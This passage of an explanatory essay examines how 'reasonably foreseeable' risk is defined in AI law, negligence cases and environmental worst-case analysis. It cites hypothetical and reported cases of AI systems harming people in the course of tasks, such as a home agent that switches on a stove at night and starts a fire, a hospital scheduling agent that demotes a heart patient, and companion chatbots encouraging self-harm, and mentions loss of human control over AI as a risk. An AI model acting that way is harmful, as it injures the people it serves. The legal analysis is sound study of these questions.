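# "Reasonably foreseeable" risk: which harms belong on the list, and whether a list can decide what mitigation is required

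## What "reasonably foreseeable" means and what the phrase decides

Legislators, courts and standards bodies use "reasonably foreseeable" to pick out the harms an organisation must think about before it acts. A harm is reasonably foreseeable if a careful person in the organisation's position, with the knowledge that person had or should have had, would have anticipated it. Judges have long used the test to decide who pays for an accident, and product-safety engineers apply it to the ways customers misuse products. Lawmakers in the European Union and California have written versions of it into their rules for advanced AI, where it must be applied to catastrophes that have never happened.

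A current case shows the difficulty. On 5 December 2026 the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government, withheld their methods and began adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. They wrote that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public. The Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic rush to tighten AI safeguards after finding cryptography flaws* reports that the US National Security Agency called the discoveries a "significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. Suppose that one of these models, or a rival's model with the same skill, is now ready for release. There is no record of anyone using an AI model to break the encryption around a payment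 system and cause losses on a national scale. Both assessments of the threat can be true, and the developer must still decide before release whether that harm is reasonably foreseeable.

### Foreseeable, foreseen, probable, conceivable

Safety engineers distinguish hazards from risks. A hazard is a source of potential harm, such as a toxic substance or a model's ability to find flaws in encryption. A risk is a possible harm described by its probability and severity. *Safety aspects* (2014), better known as Guide 51, uses the terms this way. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC wrote it for the committees that draft safety standards. The EU's AI Act defines risk in almost the same way, as shown on the European Commission's *Article 3* page of official definitions.

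In the cryptography case, the tests established the hazard but not the size of the risk. Guide 51 breaks probability into exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a harmful event, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the damage. Here exposure depends on how many systems still run the weak algorithms when somebody attacks, and both companies plan to finish moving their own systems to newer standards in the first half of 2027. That move is a mitigation, meaning a measure that lowers the probability or severity of a harm. Buying insurance is not a mitigation, because it only changes who bears the loss. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) uses "mitigation" for this reason, instead of the broader "risk treatment" found in general business standards.

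A risk can be foreseeable even if nobody foresaw it. The Civil Liability Act of New South Wales (NSW Legislation, 2002) defines a foreseeable risk as one of which the person "knew or ought to have known". If a developer never checked its model's skill at codebreaking, a court could still find the harm foreseeable on the grounds that a careful developer would have checked.

A risk can be foreseeable without being probable. In *Bigbee v. Pacific Telephone and Telegraph Co* (1983), about a man struck by a car in a telephone booth, the Supreme Court of California refused to equate foreseeable with more probable than not. Justice Mason of the High Court of Australia had already gone further in *Wyong Shire Council v Shirt* (1980), saying that a risk that is "extremely unlikely to occur" can be foreseeable if it is not "far-fetched or fanciful". The second condition excludes risks that are merely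 conceivable, such as a chain of events by which a recipe chatbot starts a war. But Mason put no number on the line between the extremely unlikely and the fanciful, and much of the argument about AI catastrophes is about where to draw it.

A speculative risk has no precedent, so its probability is estimated from arguments or models rather than a record of events. Such a risk can still be likely. *SB 53* (2025), a September 2025 staff analysis of California's AI bill from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, counted deepfakes, bias and privacy violations among the harms that had already happened. It listed widespread harm by malicious actors and loss of human control over AI among the "more speculative risks". The analysis said these risks create an "evidence dilemma", a term it took from the International AI Safety Report: a government that acts early may waste its effort,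 and one that waits for proof may find that mitigation has become impossible. The cryptography findings have made one such risk less speculative by providing evidence of the hazard, though the attack still has no precedent.

### Three jobs for one phrase

A duty to identify "reasonably foreseeable" risks requires looking for them before anything has gone wrong. Under Article 9 of the AI Act (European Commission, *Article 9*), the provider of a high-risk AI system, such as software that screens job applicants, must identify and analyse "the known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" to health, safety or fundamental rights. If the article covered only "known" risks, a provider could consider only those already in its files. Voluntary guidance for general-purpose models uses the phrase in the same way. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*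 (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) tells developers to identify "reasonably foreseeable uses, misuses, and abuses", such as help towards biological and nuclear weapons, and to update this work whenever they decide whether to proceed with a major stage of development or deployment.

The search has to cover misuse, and the definitions of misuse come from ordinary product safety. Guide 51 defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that the supplier did not intend but that "can result from readily predictable human behaviour", including the behaviour of children and elderly people. Article 3(13) of the AI Act adapts this to cover use that "may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems". The reference to other systems extends the definition to harm that arises when one AI system interacts with another. The rest is circular because it uses "reasonably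 foreseeable" to define "reasonably foreseeable". The explanatory passage from the Act's preamble on the European Commission's *Recital 65* page avoids this by using Guide 51's phrase, "readily predictable human behaviour".

That wording fits household goods well. Guide 51 asks drafters to consider uses that they can predict from "the collective experience of the end user population", and manufacturers have decades of experience of what toddlers put in their mouths. No user population has experience of a model that can break encryption. A strict reading of the borrowed test would exclude the first misuse of every new capability, which would be odd in a law about new technology. But nobody needs experience of AI to predict that thieves will use a tool that opens bank records. Whether a misuse is foreseeable therefore depends on how generally one describes it, and the definitions do not fix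 the level of generality.

The phrase also filters which risks go on a list. The AI Act attaches special duties to "systemic risk", its term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models, and Article 3(65) extends the term to "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects", whether these fall on fundamental rights, on public security, on people's health and safety, or on society at large. The Act's rules on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, by the timetable in DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*. California's filter is finer. In the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of property damage, through one of three listed kinds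 of model conduct. (The missing "reasonably" may not matter much. The New South Wales definition also does without it, and gets the same effect from "ought to have known".)

The encryption case has different results under the European and Californian tests. In Europe, a break-in on a national scale has a good claim to be a systemic risk because it plainly affects public security. In California, the harm can count if the model carries out the attack without meaningful human oversight, but it probably does not count if the model only advises a human thief, even if the thief steals billions.

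After an accident, the phrase limits who has to pay. To win a negligence claim in New South Wales, an injured person must show that the risk was foreseeable and "not insignificant", and that a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have taken the precaution that the defendant did not. Nearly every accident looks predictable in hindsight. *Roads and Traffic Authority of NSW v Dederer* (2007), a High Court of Australia case, concerned a 14-year-old who was partly paralysed after diving from a bridge. Young people had long jumped and dived from it without a reported injury. Justice Gummow insisted that a court must assess the authority's conduct looking forward from before the accident, and the authority won.

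A reading of the phrase that suits one of these jobs may suit another badly. Looking for a risk usually costs far less than compensating people for the harm it causes, so someone can consistently want a broad reading when a developer is deciding what to test for and a narrow one when a court is deciding who pays. Some disputes over whether a catastrophe is "foreseeable" probably arise because people have different jobs in mind.

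### A standard among rules

Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. A rule, such as "do not drive above 100 kilometres an hour", specifies in advance what conduct is allowed. A standard, such as "drive at a reasonable speed", names a quality and leaves someone to judge in each case whether the conduct had it. Rules are easy to apply and predict, but they prohibit some harmless conduct and allow some dangerous conduct. Standards can take account of the facts of each case, but how they apply is uncertain until someone with authority has ruled.

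SB 53 contains both rules and standards. It covers models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heaviest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Anyone with the figures can check whether these rules apply. A model trained with slightly less computing power falls outside them, even if it is just as good at breaking codes. "Foreseeable and material" is a standard, and calculation alone can't settle whether a risk meets it. The legislature's findings also rely on this standard, stating that safety will depend in part on developers taking due care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks".

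Critics have attacked foreseeability as a standard for more than a century. In *Foreseeability Conventions*, Witt and Savige (2023) report the usual criticism that it is "hopelessly indeterminate", since a judge can make almost any consequence foreseeable or unforeseeable by choosing how to describe what happened. They add that the law still relies on it across a wide range of fields, and they treat its survival as a puzzle. The criticism applies more strongly to AI than to road accidents. Courts have ruled on thousands of collisions, so a driver's lawyer can look up how similar cases were decided. A developer, who is usually the first to describe the risk, has no such record to consult when weighing the first AI-assisted attack on encryption.

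### From the list to the mitigation

Risk management has a usual order of work. After a planning stage that sets the scope and the criteria, Ziosi and colleagues describe four steps:

- Identify: find the hazards and the events by which they could lead to harm.
- Analyse: estimate how likely each harm is and how severe it would be.
- Evaluate: compare that estimate with an acceptance criterion, the stated level of risk below which the activity may go ahead.
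- Mitigate: reduce any risk that is above that level until it is acceptable.

Foreseeability is mainly used to identify risks. In the ISO/IEC Guide 51 procedure, the word appears where the designer works out how people will use the product and what hazards could follow, but not where the designer decides how much risk reduction is enough. That decision depends on a separate idea, "tolerable risk", which is based on "the current values of society". Under Article 9, the test is likewise whether the remaining risk is "judged to be acceptable". Mason made the same distinction in *Wyong Shire Council v Shirt*, saying that once a risk counts as foreseeable, the court must still weigh its magnitude and probability against the expense and difficulty of addressing it.

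On paper, listing a risk requires only some analysis of it. In practice, leaving a risk off the list can matter a good deal. If a law's duties apply only to listed risks, a developer has no duty under that law to analyse or reduce an unlisted one.

People who accept all these definitions still disagree about what belongs on a list and what a list can do. Some people follow negligence law and think it is enough that the general kind of harm was foreseeable, even if nobody could have predicted how it would come about. More sceptical people would list only risks backed by credible evidence, so that developers do not spend effort on guesses. Supporters of a short, fixed list want a law or policy to name the risks in advance so that outsiders can check whether a developer has dealt with them. Others prefer a broad, open list, to which the developer must add every risk that meets a general description,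 because the worst harm may be one that nobody has named yet. Still others think no list should decide the mitigation, which ought to depend on the size of each risk and what can be done about it.

These views differ on how improbable a catastrophe can be and still count as reasonably foreseeable, on what a developer ought to know or find out about its own model, and on how much the existing lists leave out.

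## The case for asking only whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable

Many negligence scholars think AI's unpredictability is less of a problem for negligence law than it seems, because the law does not require a defendant to predict an accident in detail. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, says that negligence requires a foreseeable category of harm, "not the precise harm that occurs". A developer whose model can break encryption should therefore expect thieves to steal money with it, even if the developer cannot predict which bank they will target or which flaw they will exploit.

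On this view, a risk list would contain kinds of harm rather than detailed scenarios. "Theft by breaking encryption" would be an entry, and a developer could not remove it just because no such theft has happened yet. The contents of the list then depend on how broadly a kind of harm may be defined, which judges were arguing about long before AI agents existed.

### Oil, paraffin and molten cyanide

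The best-known cases are three appeals that judges in London decided in the early 1960s. In *The Wagon Mound* (1961), a ship's crew carelessly spilled furnace oil into Sydney Harbour. The oil drifted to a wharf where men were welding, and about two days later it caught fire and burned the wharf. The trial judge found that the ship's operators could not reasonably have known that this oil would burn when spread on water. They could have expected it to foul the slipways, but fouling and fire are different kinds of damage. The Privy Council, which then heard appeals from Australia, held that the operators did not have to pay for the fire. Under an older English rule, a careless person had to pay for every direct consequence, foreseeable or not.

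In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), a Scottish case, Post Office workers in Edinburgh took a break and left an open manhole under a tent, with paraffin lamps around it. An eight-year-old boy went in to explore, a lamp fell down the hole, and the paraffin vapour exploded and burned him badly. Nobody would have expected an explosion, but the House of Lords decided it was enough for liability that anyone could have expected a child to burn himself on a paraffin lamp.

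In *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing* (1964), a factory worker knocked an asbestos-cement cover into a bath of molten cyanide. A minute or two later the heat set off a chemical change in the cover, and the liquid erupted over a man standing nearby. No one in the industry had known that the cover could do this. The injured man's lawyers argued from *Hughes* that a splash was foreseeable and would burn people, so burns from the liquid were a foreseeable kind of harm. The Court of Appeal disagreed, treating an eruption as a different kind of accident from a splash.

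*Hughes* and *Doughty* are hard to reconcile. In each, a hot or flammable substance known to be dangerous burned somebody in a way nobody expected. The judges in *Hughes* described the harm as burning, while the judges in *Doughty* described it more narrowly as burning by eruption. Neither court gave a rule for choosing between the descriptions. Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, cites *Hughes* among several cases to show that British courts often lean towards people who have suffered bodily injury. They do, but this doesn't explain why the two cases differ, because Doughty had also suffered bodily injury.

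English judges are less strict about whether the size of the harm was foreseeable. In *Vacwell Engineering v BDH Chemicals* (1971), a supplier failed to warn a customer that a chemical reacts violently with water. The judge thought a small explosion was foreseeable and held the supplier liable for an enormous one, which killed a physicist. By that reasoning, a developer who should have expected small-scale AI-assisted theft could not escape liability because the actual theft was a national disaster. American courts may be less willing to do this. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024), van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung note that judges sometimes limit a company's liability for very large harms because they consider "enormous" or "indeterminate" liability unfair.

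### Where American courts ask the question

Someone who sues for negligence in the United States must prove five things: that the defendant owed a duty of care, that the defendant breached it, that there was an injury, that the breach in fact caused the injury, and that the breach was also its "proximate" cause. Foreseeability comes up under duty, breach and proximate cause, and is used differently in each.

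Duty is a question of law, so a judge decides it, often before trial. If the judge finds no duty, the case ends and no jury hears the evidence.

The jury usually decides breach by asking whether the defendant took reasonable care. Jurors weigh the risk against the available precautions, much as Justice Mason described in *Wyong Shire Council v Shirt*. American judges often express this weighing as the Hand formula. The exact injury that resulted does not affect whether the defendant was negligent. Abungu borrows an illustration from the law professor W. Jonathan Cardi, in which two friends drink the same amount and drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers. They are equally negligent because they exposed other people to the same range of dangers.

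Proximate cause limits how far liability extends, and it too usually goes to the jury. A Connecticut court asked in 1983 whether the injury was "of the same general nature as the foreseeable risk", which is close to the *Hughes* test. But Abungu also reports that most state courts tell juries to consider the particular injury and victim, and that a claim can fail on proximate cause because the chain of events was unexpected or the victim stood outside the zone of danger. Yet in the two old cases he cites for those limits, the courts found the injury foreseeable. In one, a collision sent a railway engine around a circular track until it hit a passenger train a second time. In the other, a taxi crashed into a building and loosened a stone, which fell and killed a bystander while workers were removing the taxi.

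The argument over at which of these stages foreseeability should matter most goes back to *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad Co.* (1928). Railway guards helping a man onto a moving train knocked a parcel out of his arms. It held fireworks, which exploded, and some scales fell on Helen Palsgraf, who was standing well away on the platform. Benjamin Cardozo, writing for the majority of New York's highest court, held that the railroad owed her no duty. He reasoned that a person owes care only to those whom he could foresee endangering, and that nothing about a small parcel suggested danger to someone at that distance. William Andrews, dissenting, thought that everyone owes a duty of care to the world at large, and that foreseeability belongs under proximate cause, where a jury can weigh it along with fairness and practical policy.

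The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes summaries of the common law called Restatements, which courts often follow. Its Restatement (Third) of Torts moved towards Andrews's view and removed foreseeability from the question of duty. Supporters of this change argue that judges misuse foreseeability when they rule on duty, by deciding questions of fact that belong to juries. Courts in Arizona and Wisconsin have made the same change, and Kentucky followed in 2013 and New Mexico in 2014.

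Cardi surveyed every American jurisdiction in 2011 and found foreseeability "nearly ubiquitous" in decisions about duty, but the courts disagreed about what had to be foreseeable. Roughly equal shares asked about the harm, harm to this plaintiff, the risk, or foreseeability in general. Most examined the particular injury or risk. Others asked whether the injury belonged to a class of risk that the defendant had created, though this often drew them back into the details. Only a handful consistently asked the general question that negligence scholars recommend for AI. Abungu thinks little has changed since. Herbosch's rule is therefore a fair account of breach but a poor description of how most American judges decide duty.

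### One stove, three descriptions

Abungu opens with a case in which an AI agent controls a home's thermostat, kitchen appliances and electric stove. One night, while the resident is asleep, the agent turns on the stove. Something flammable nearby catches fire, and the resident suffers burns and smoke inhalation.

Suppose the logs show that the agent found a calendar entry for an early breakfast and treated it as an instruction to preheat the stove at 3 a.m. A tea towel lying on the burner caught fire. The resident sues the developer, and the lawyers on each side describe what had to be foreseeable in different ways.

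| Description of the harm | Foreseeable to a careful developer? | Effect on the case |
|---|---|---|
| Physical injury caused by an AI agent that controls household devices | Yes, for almost any such agent | The claim gets past the duty stage, but nobody has learned what the developer should have done |
| Fire from a stove that the agent turns on while nobody is watching | Yes, to anyone who connects software to a stove | The jury can ask about a cut-off timer, or a rule that a person must confirm before anything heats up |
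| Fire from a tea towel after the agent mistakes a calendar entry for an order to preheat | No | A judge who accepts this description at the duty stage dismisses the claim |

Every row of the table describes the same fire. The resident's lawyer will argue for a description near the top and the developer's lawyer for the one at the bottom, and whoever wins that argument will probably win on foreseeability. The state matters too. By Abungu's account, Oregon courts presume the duty, while courts in Iowa and Nebraska presume it unless there is a strong reason of policy or principle against it. New York courts look closely at the facts of each case, so the tea towel could lead a court there to dismiss the claim before it reached a jury.

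The middle description is more useful in practice because it matches the precautions a developer can take. A timer that cuts the power after a few minutes would probably have prevented this fire, and it would work equally well if the agent had misheard a television or obeyed a hacker's message. The developer did not need to foresee the reason for the mistake to guard against it. "Physical injury" is too general to identify a particular precaution, while at the level of the tea towel the only precaution is one that nobody would have thought of.

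### Abungu's argument from design choices

A developer will reply that the stove case differs from the old accidents because the crew in Sydney Harbour could at least have learned how oil behaves. Deep-learning systems are opaque even to the people who build them, and an agent acts without anyone checking each step. If its own engineers could not foresee what it would do, the developer will argue, a reasonable person could not have either. Several legal scholars have argued along these lines that the ordinary foreseeability test may not work for AI.

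Abungu's answer starts from abstraction, the engineering practice of specifying a component only by its inputs, its outputs and the relation between the two. In an example he takes from Selbst, Venkatasubramanian and Kumar, the designer of a coffee machine treats water and beans as inputs and coffee as the output, and ignores where the beans come from. Engineers choose what to include, usually for reasons of cost and efficiency or to satisfy existing law.

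Abungu then says that the opacity of AI agents results from choices of the same sort. Developers could use decision trees, rule-based systems or small neural networks, which are easier to inspect. They use much larger networks because those are more accurate and can do more. Autonomy also results from developers' choices. In reinforcement learning, for instance, developers specify a reward and let the model learn how to obtain it, so they give up the ability to say what it will do in every situation.

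He therefore concludes that it would be unfair for a developer to escape a claim by pointing to unpredictability that it built into the product. He finds support in cases where a defendant's own conduct made it hard for the victim to prove what happened. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters fired in the direction of a third man, who could not show whose shot had hit him. The Supreme Court of California put the burden of proof on the hunters.

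His proposed remedy is narrower than this reasoning might suggest. It covers only bodily or psychological injury, only claims against developers, and only agents that can carry out tasks of several steps with little or no human oversight. In these cases, he wants judges at the duty stage to treat any personal injury from an agent's misuse, misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with what people intended) or malfunction as foreseeable. States that already presume a duty would change little, though he would let policy reasons defeat the presumption only in extraordinary circumstances, such as a serious threat to national security. States that examine each case closely at this stage would have to switch to considering only the general category of harm. Juries in every state would still examine the facts under breach and proximate cause, so a developer could still win by showing it had taken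 care.

He applies this to a hospital whose scheduling agent wrongly moves a heart patient down the surgery list, and the patient dies. In a state whose courts look at the particulars, the developer can argue that the error arose from an unusual interaction between the agent's planning and the hospital's data, and may get the case dismissed. Under his rule, the death is a personal injury from a malfunction or misalignment, and the court goes on to ask whether the developer tested and deployed the agent carefully.

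Abungu answers several objections to his premise. One is that the technology is inherently opaque, whatever developers prefer. He replies that building such complex systems is itself an extension of abstraction, and that developers could draw their boundaries with more thought for the consequences. Another is that companies spend heavily on interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model. He regards this research as a late attempt to repair a problem the companies had accepted for the sake of performance. A third is that the whole industry builds models this way. He replies that courts have long held that a common practice can still be careless.

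The reply about opacity is the weakest of these. Nobody can build a capable general-purpose agent out of a decision tree, so the choice is often whether to offer such an agent at all. A developer who offers one has still chosen to sell a product that will sometimes behave unexpectedly. That is a good reason for developers to bear the cost of surprises, and it is close to the usual case for strict liability, under which a defendant pays even if it was careful. It does much less to show that any given surprise was foreseeable. The law professors Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating make a related objection to removing foreseeability from duty, because people cannot take extra precautions against harms they cannot anticipate. Abungu answers that foreseeability still operates at the later stages, and that a duty might push developers towards more transparent designs and safer choices of abstraction.

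His focus on the duty stage is easier to defend. Kentucky's courts abandoned the close, particular inquiry because judges had been using it to dismiss too many claims. This evidence comes from one state and not from AI cases, but it shows that the obstacle he describes is real. However, his reform mostly moves the argument over the tea towel to the proximate cause stage, where a jury can still decide that the chain of events was too strange. Weil, whom Abungu cites as an ally, calls for a broad reading at that stage.

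### Errors, tests and arrangements

Herbosch sees less need for reform. His argument is mainly about deployers, the people and firms that use AI agents, though he extends it to developers. He argues that everybody knows AI systems make errors, and that the consequences of an error are usually obvious from the task. A tool that reads scans will misread some, and a self-driving car may collide with something. He concludes that relying on such a system is like taking any other risk, and that the question is whether taking it was reasonable. He attributes much of the worry about foreseeability to "technological exceptionalism", the habit of assuming that a new technology needs new law.

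Herbosch qualified this in April 2025, writing that current systems perform specific tasks but that a future "strong AI" might behave so unexpectedly that even the category of harm would be unpredictable. His description of current systems has dated quickly. Abungu's examples of agents already in use include products that operate websites and desktop software on a user's behalf and coordinate teams of sub-agents. A general agent can cause more kinds of harm than a scan reader, so its developer has more categories to consider. Most of them are still familiar, such as theft, fire and bad medical advice. Herbosch's qualification would matter most for a harm that fits no familiar category, where the kind-of-harm test is of little use.

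Even where the category of harm is clear, a victim may struggle to win a negligence claim. In *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* (2025), Herbosch concedes that it is often hard to tell whether an injury came from careless development or from the ordinary imperfection of a good system. He wants claims against developers to rely heavily on products liability, the separate body of law on defective goods. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, would bring a malfunction doctrine from products liability into negligence.

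Rane, in *The Foreseeability Paradox*, is more concerned with who can foresee harm at all. The paradox is that ordinary people cannot predict harmful AI behaviour by instinct, while the companies that could learn to predict it have the least incentive to try. People guess what others will do by imagining their thoughts and motives, and this habit misleads them when they apply it to a machine that talks like a person. One image classifier seemed to recognise wolves very well until researchers found that it was detecting snow, which appeared in the background of most of its wolf photographs.

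Rane therefore wants courts to presume that AI behaviour is less predictable than human behaviour, and to make the developer produce evidence if it says otherwise. The questions Rane would have courts ask are mostly about testing:

- Did the developer test for pitfalls that AI researchers already know about, such as racial bias or confused concepts?
- Did the tests cover a representative sample of real uses, as confirmed by an outsider?
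- Did anyone remove or suppress unpleasant results?
- Who supplied the test data, and can third parties examine it?
- Could unpredictable behaviour do serious harm in this use, and can a person override it?

These are good questions, but they bear more on whether the developer was careful than on whether the harm was foreseeable, and they do not settle how generally to describe the harm. Rane's example shows why the description matters. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian whom its system had not recognised as a jaywalker. Rane imagines that the training data had instead lacked only red-headed jaywalkers, and asks whether the company could then say that it should not have been expected to know. Any developer of a self-driving car should expect jaywalkers, but no one would predict a failure that depended on hair colour. The company has an excuse if the legal question is about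 red-headed jaywalkers, but if it is about jaywalkers in general, the red hair is only a detail of how the accident happened.

*Locating fault for AI harms* (2025) offers a way to choose between those descriptions. In it, Fraser and Suzor draw on system safety, an engineering approach that looks for the causes of accidents in whole arrangements of people, equipment and organisations. They propose treating an AI hazard as a set of social and technical conditions rather than a single wrong output with a single technical cause. The conditions include what the system allows people to do, where they use it and how the organisations around it work. Because different companies control different conditions, the approach also helps to show which of them could have foreseen the harm and what each could have done about it.

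Fraser, in *Using existing legal frameworks to ensure AI accountability*, applies this test to companion chatbots, some of which have encouraged users to harm themselves and have drawn lawsuits. No engineer could have predicted a chatbot's exact words. But companies marketed some of these products to people with mental illness, made them available to children and let users choose cruel or possessive personas. Computer scientists have known since the 1960s that people become attached to even very crude conversational programs. Fraser argues that, given those facts, it takes only a moment's thought to foresee dependency, manipulation and encouragement to self-harm.

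The same approach leads to the middle row of the stove table. The hazard was an agent controlling a heating element while nobody was awake, with no automatic cut-off. People set up every part of that arrangement and could have seen the danger without knowing anything about calendars or tea towels.

Some dispute that looking at categories or conditions removes the problem. *Bridging the Gap Between Tort Law and Unforeseeable AI Errors* argues that AI produces unusual and sometimes unforeseeable errors, which leave a "foreseeability gap" in tort law. It proposes basing liability on the reason for the failure, which would require developers to keep records of how they built their systems. This proposal is nearly the opposite of Fraser and Suzor's advice. Such records would help a great deal when the reason can be found, but a victim whose house has burned down would be worse off if the case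 depended on an explanation that nobody could find.

### If the kind is broad enough, everything is foreseeable

The obvious objection to this view is the old criticism, which Witt and Savige report, that a judge can make almost any harm foreseeable by describing it broadly. "An AI system causes injury" covers the stove, the hospital and the end of civilisation, so a test that uses this description does not distinguish between them. Abungu's category of misuse, misalignment and malfunction is also broad, and excludes very little that an agent could do to a person's body.

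Abungu would reply that a developer who owes a duty has not yet lost the case, because the plaintiff must still show that the developer was careless and that the carelessness was closely enough connected to the injury. He also limits the category to personal injury, which excludes purely financial losses. This is a good answer for a court, which can still reject the claim at a later stage, but it is less help to someone compiling a risk list. The entry "personal injury from malfunction" would make the list complete in a sense, but a developer could read it and still have no idea what to test.

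The Restatement (Third) has a better answer. It makes a defendant liable only for harms that result from the risks that made the conduct careless. In its best-known illustration, a hunter hands a loaded shotgun to a child, who drops it and breaks her toe. The gun does not go off. Handing it over was careless because the child might have shot somebody, so the hunter is not liable for the broken toe. Describing both harms as "injury by gun" does not satisfy the rule, because that description is too broad to show why the hunter was careless.

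This rule, like the timer in the stove case, ties the level of generality to the reason for taking care. Applying it still takes judgment. In *Doughty*, the injured man could argue that the factory should have kept the cover out of the bath because hot liquid might burn someone, while the factory could argue that the only reason to keep it out was the risk of a splash. But the rule shortens the argument, because each side has to connect its description of the harm to something the defendant should have done differently.

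No rule has made courts' rulings on foreseeability consistent. Van der Merwe and colleagues call foreseeability a "somewhat nebulous and pliable concept" and suspect that courts sometimes declare an injury unforeseeable because liability seems unfair. They expect states to disagree about whether developers are liable when their models help criminals, much as states have disagreed about whether gun manufacturers are liable for mass shootings. Public warnings about misuse, including the developers' own, make it harder to call such misuse unforeseeable. But some courts have protected gun manufacturers from liability for misuse that everyone agreed was foreseeable.

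The fire in Sydney Harbour is the plainest example, because it went to the Privy Council twice and the court reached opposite answers using the same test. In the second case, *The Wagon Mound (No 2)* (1966), the owners of two ships damaged at the wharf sued the same defendant. This time the trial judge found on the evidence that a ship's engineer would have seen fire as a possibility, though a very remote one, and the Privy Council held the defendant liable. The wharf's owners had a reason not to press that evidence in the earlier case, because their own welders had kept working above the oil, and if the ship's engineer could have foreseen a fire, so could they.

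Defenders of the general-kind view can rightly say that a narrower test would not be more consistent, since lawyers would then argue about which details to include. They can also rightly say that a judge who applies a fixed category at the duty stage has less discretion than one who weighs every fact. But juries in different counties could still decide similar cases differently.

Unlike those juries, the writer of a risk list can decide how generally to describe a harm before an accident happens. A court chooses its description afterward, when each side knows which wording will win. If a list entry reads "fire from a stove that the agent turns on unattended", the developer knows to fit a timer.

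## The case for listing only risks backed by credible evidence

A precisely worded entry can still lack evidence. "Mass poisoning by an agent that has secretly learned chemistry from the household's recipes" is as specific as an entry about an unattended stove, and it even suggests precautions, but nobody has a reason to believe it. People who want evidence before a risk goes on the list would leave this one off until somebody finds some. They worry mainly that imaginary harms will take a safety team's time away from real ones.

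The fullest test of this view has been in American environmental law. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which President Nixon signed on 1 January 1970, requires federal agencies to publish an environmental impact statement before any major action that would significantly affect the environment, such as permitting a port. NEPA governs only procedure, so an agency that has properly described a danger may still go ahead with the action. Lawsuits are therefore mostly about what the statement has to describe.

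### The worst case rule

In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality, the office under the President that oversees NEPA, wrote a regulation for agencies that did not know what effects their projects would have. The Federal Register (1986) reprints it in the notice that replaced it. An agency first had to disclose that it lacked information. If the missing facts were essential to choosing between alternatives and not exorbitantly expensive to get, the agency had to get them. If they cost too much or could not be obtained with existing science, it had to weigh the need for the project against the possible harm. If it still wanted to proceed, it had to include a "worst case analysis" and say how probable the worst case was.

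Under this rule, an agency had to discuss a possible catastrophe even if its probability was low, and report that low probability. In *Don't Gut Worst Case Analysis*, Yost (1983), the rule's lead drafter, gave the examples of a dam near an earthquake fault, a toxic waste site on land that floods, and a tanker of liquefied gas bound for treacherous straits. *Worst Case Analysis* (Masterman, 1989) describes a less dramatic example from guidance the Council issued in 1981, in which an agency that did not know how many young fish a cooling-water plant would trap had to consider the loss of the whole fishery.

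McChesney (1983) notes in *CEQ's "Worst Case Analysis" Rule for EISs* that the first appeals court to interpret the rule had a case well suited to it. The Fifth Circuit's *Sierra Club v. Sigler* (1983) concerned permits for an oil terminal in Galveston Bay, Texas. The terminal would take supertankers of up to 320,000 tons, more than six times the size of the average tanker already using the bay. Of the state's commercial fishing, 98% relied on fish that spend part of their lives in the bay. The Army Corps of Engineers had modelled an average spill over its first 24 hours and concluded that any spill would do only minor damage to the bay. The Sierra Club wanted to know what would happen if a supertanker lost its entire cargo.

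The government called that too remote to discuss. The judges answered that the regulation already dealt with remoteness by requiring the agency to state the probability alongside the analysis. The analysis would not have been guesswork, since the Corps could have built on its 24-hour model and existing data about tides and currents, as Fogleman points out in *Worst Case Analyses*. But the court added in a footnote that agencies need not study "phantasmagoria hypothesized without a firm basis in evidence".

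The next cases tested that limit. The Bureau of Land Management sprayed herbicides on forests near Medford, Oregon, to help timber grow, and one of its own experts conceded that scientists were unsure whether the herbicide 2,4-D caused cancer. In *Southern Oregon Citizens Against Toxic Sprays, Inc. v. Clark* (1983), the Ninth Circuit ordered a worst case analysis and rejected the Bureau's argument that it could leave out harms it thought improbable. The court acknowledged that the Galveston case was different, because a supertanker wreck was unlikely but would certainly do damage, whereas nobody knew whether the Oregon spraying could hurt anyone. It held that the rule covered both situations.

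In 1984 the same court went further in *Save Our Ecosystems v. Clark*. It told the agencies to assume in their analyses that the herbicides caused cancer, whether or not credible data supported this, because no one had established a safe dose. On 1 March that year a district judge, James Burns, stopped herbicide spraying on federal forest land across Oregon and beyond until the agencies had completed these analyses. The resulting documents could include strange scenarios. The Los Angeles Times (1989) described one from the Forest Service in which a helicopter accidentally sprays a person who then drinks tainted water, eats tainted food and walks into sprayed land. A court found another agency's analysis, of pesticides for gypsy moths, too technical to meet the rule that impact statements must be clear, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Oregon Envtl. Council v. Kunzman* (1985).

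The government asked the Supreme Court to overturn the Oregon ruling. The Justice Department's *Reply Brief for the Petitioners* (1984) argued that NEPA did not exist to "reward fertile imaginations" and that agencies had limited time and money. The Court declined to hear the case. The complaint about wasted effort was fair for the herbicide scenarios, but the rule is unlikely to have overwhelmed the government. Yost counted fewer than five published decisions on the rule in its first four years, when agencies prepared impact statements for fewer than 500 projects a year.

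### From a probability test to an evidence test

The Council first tried to fix the problem with a probability threshold. Guidance it proposed in August 1983 would have let agencies ignore effects with an "extremely low probability" by treating them as not reasonably foreseeable.

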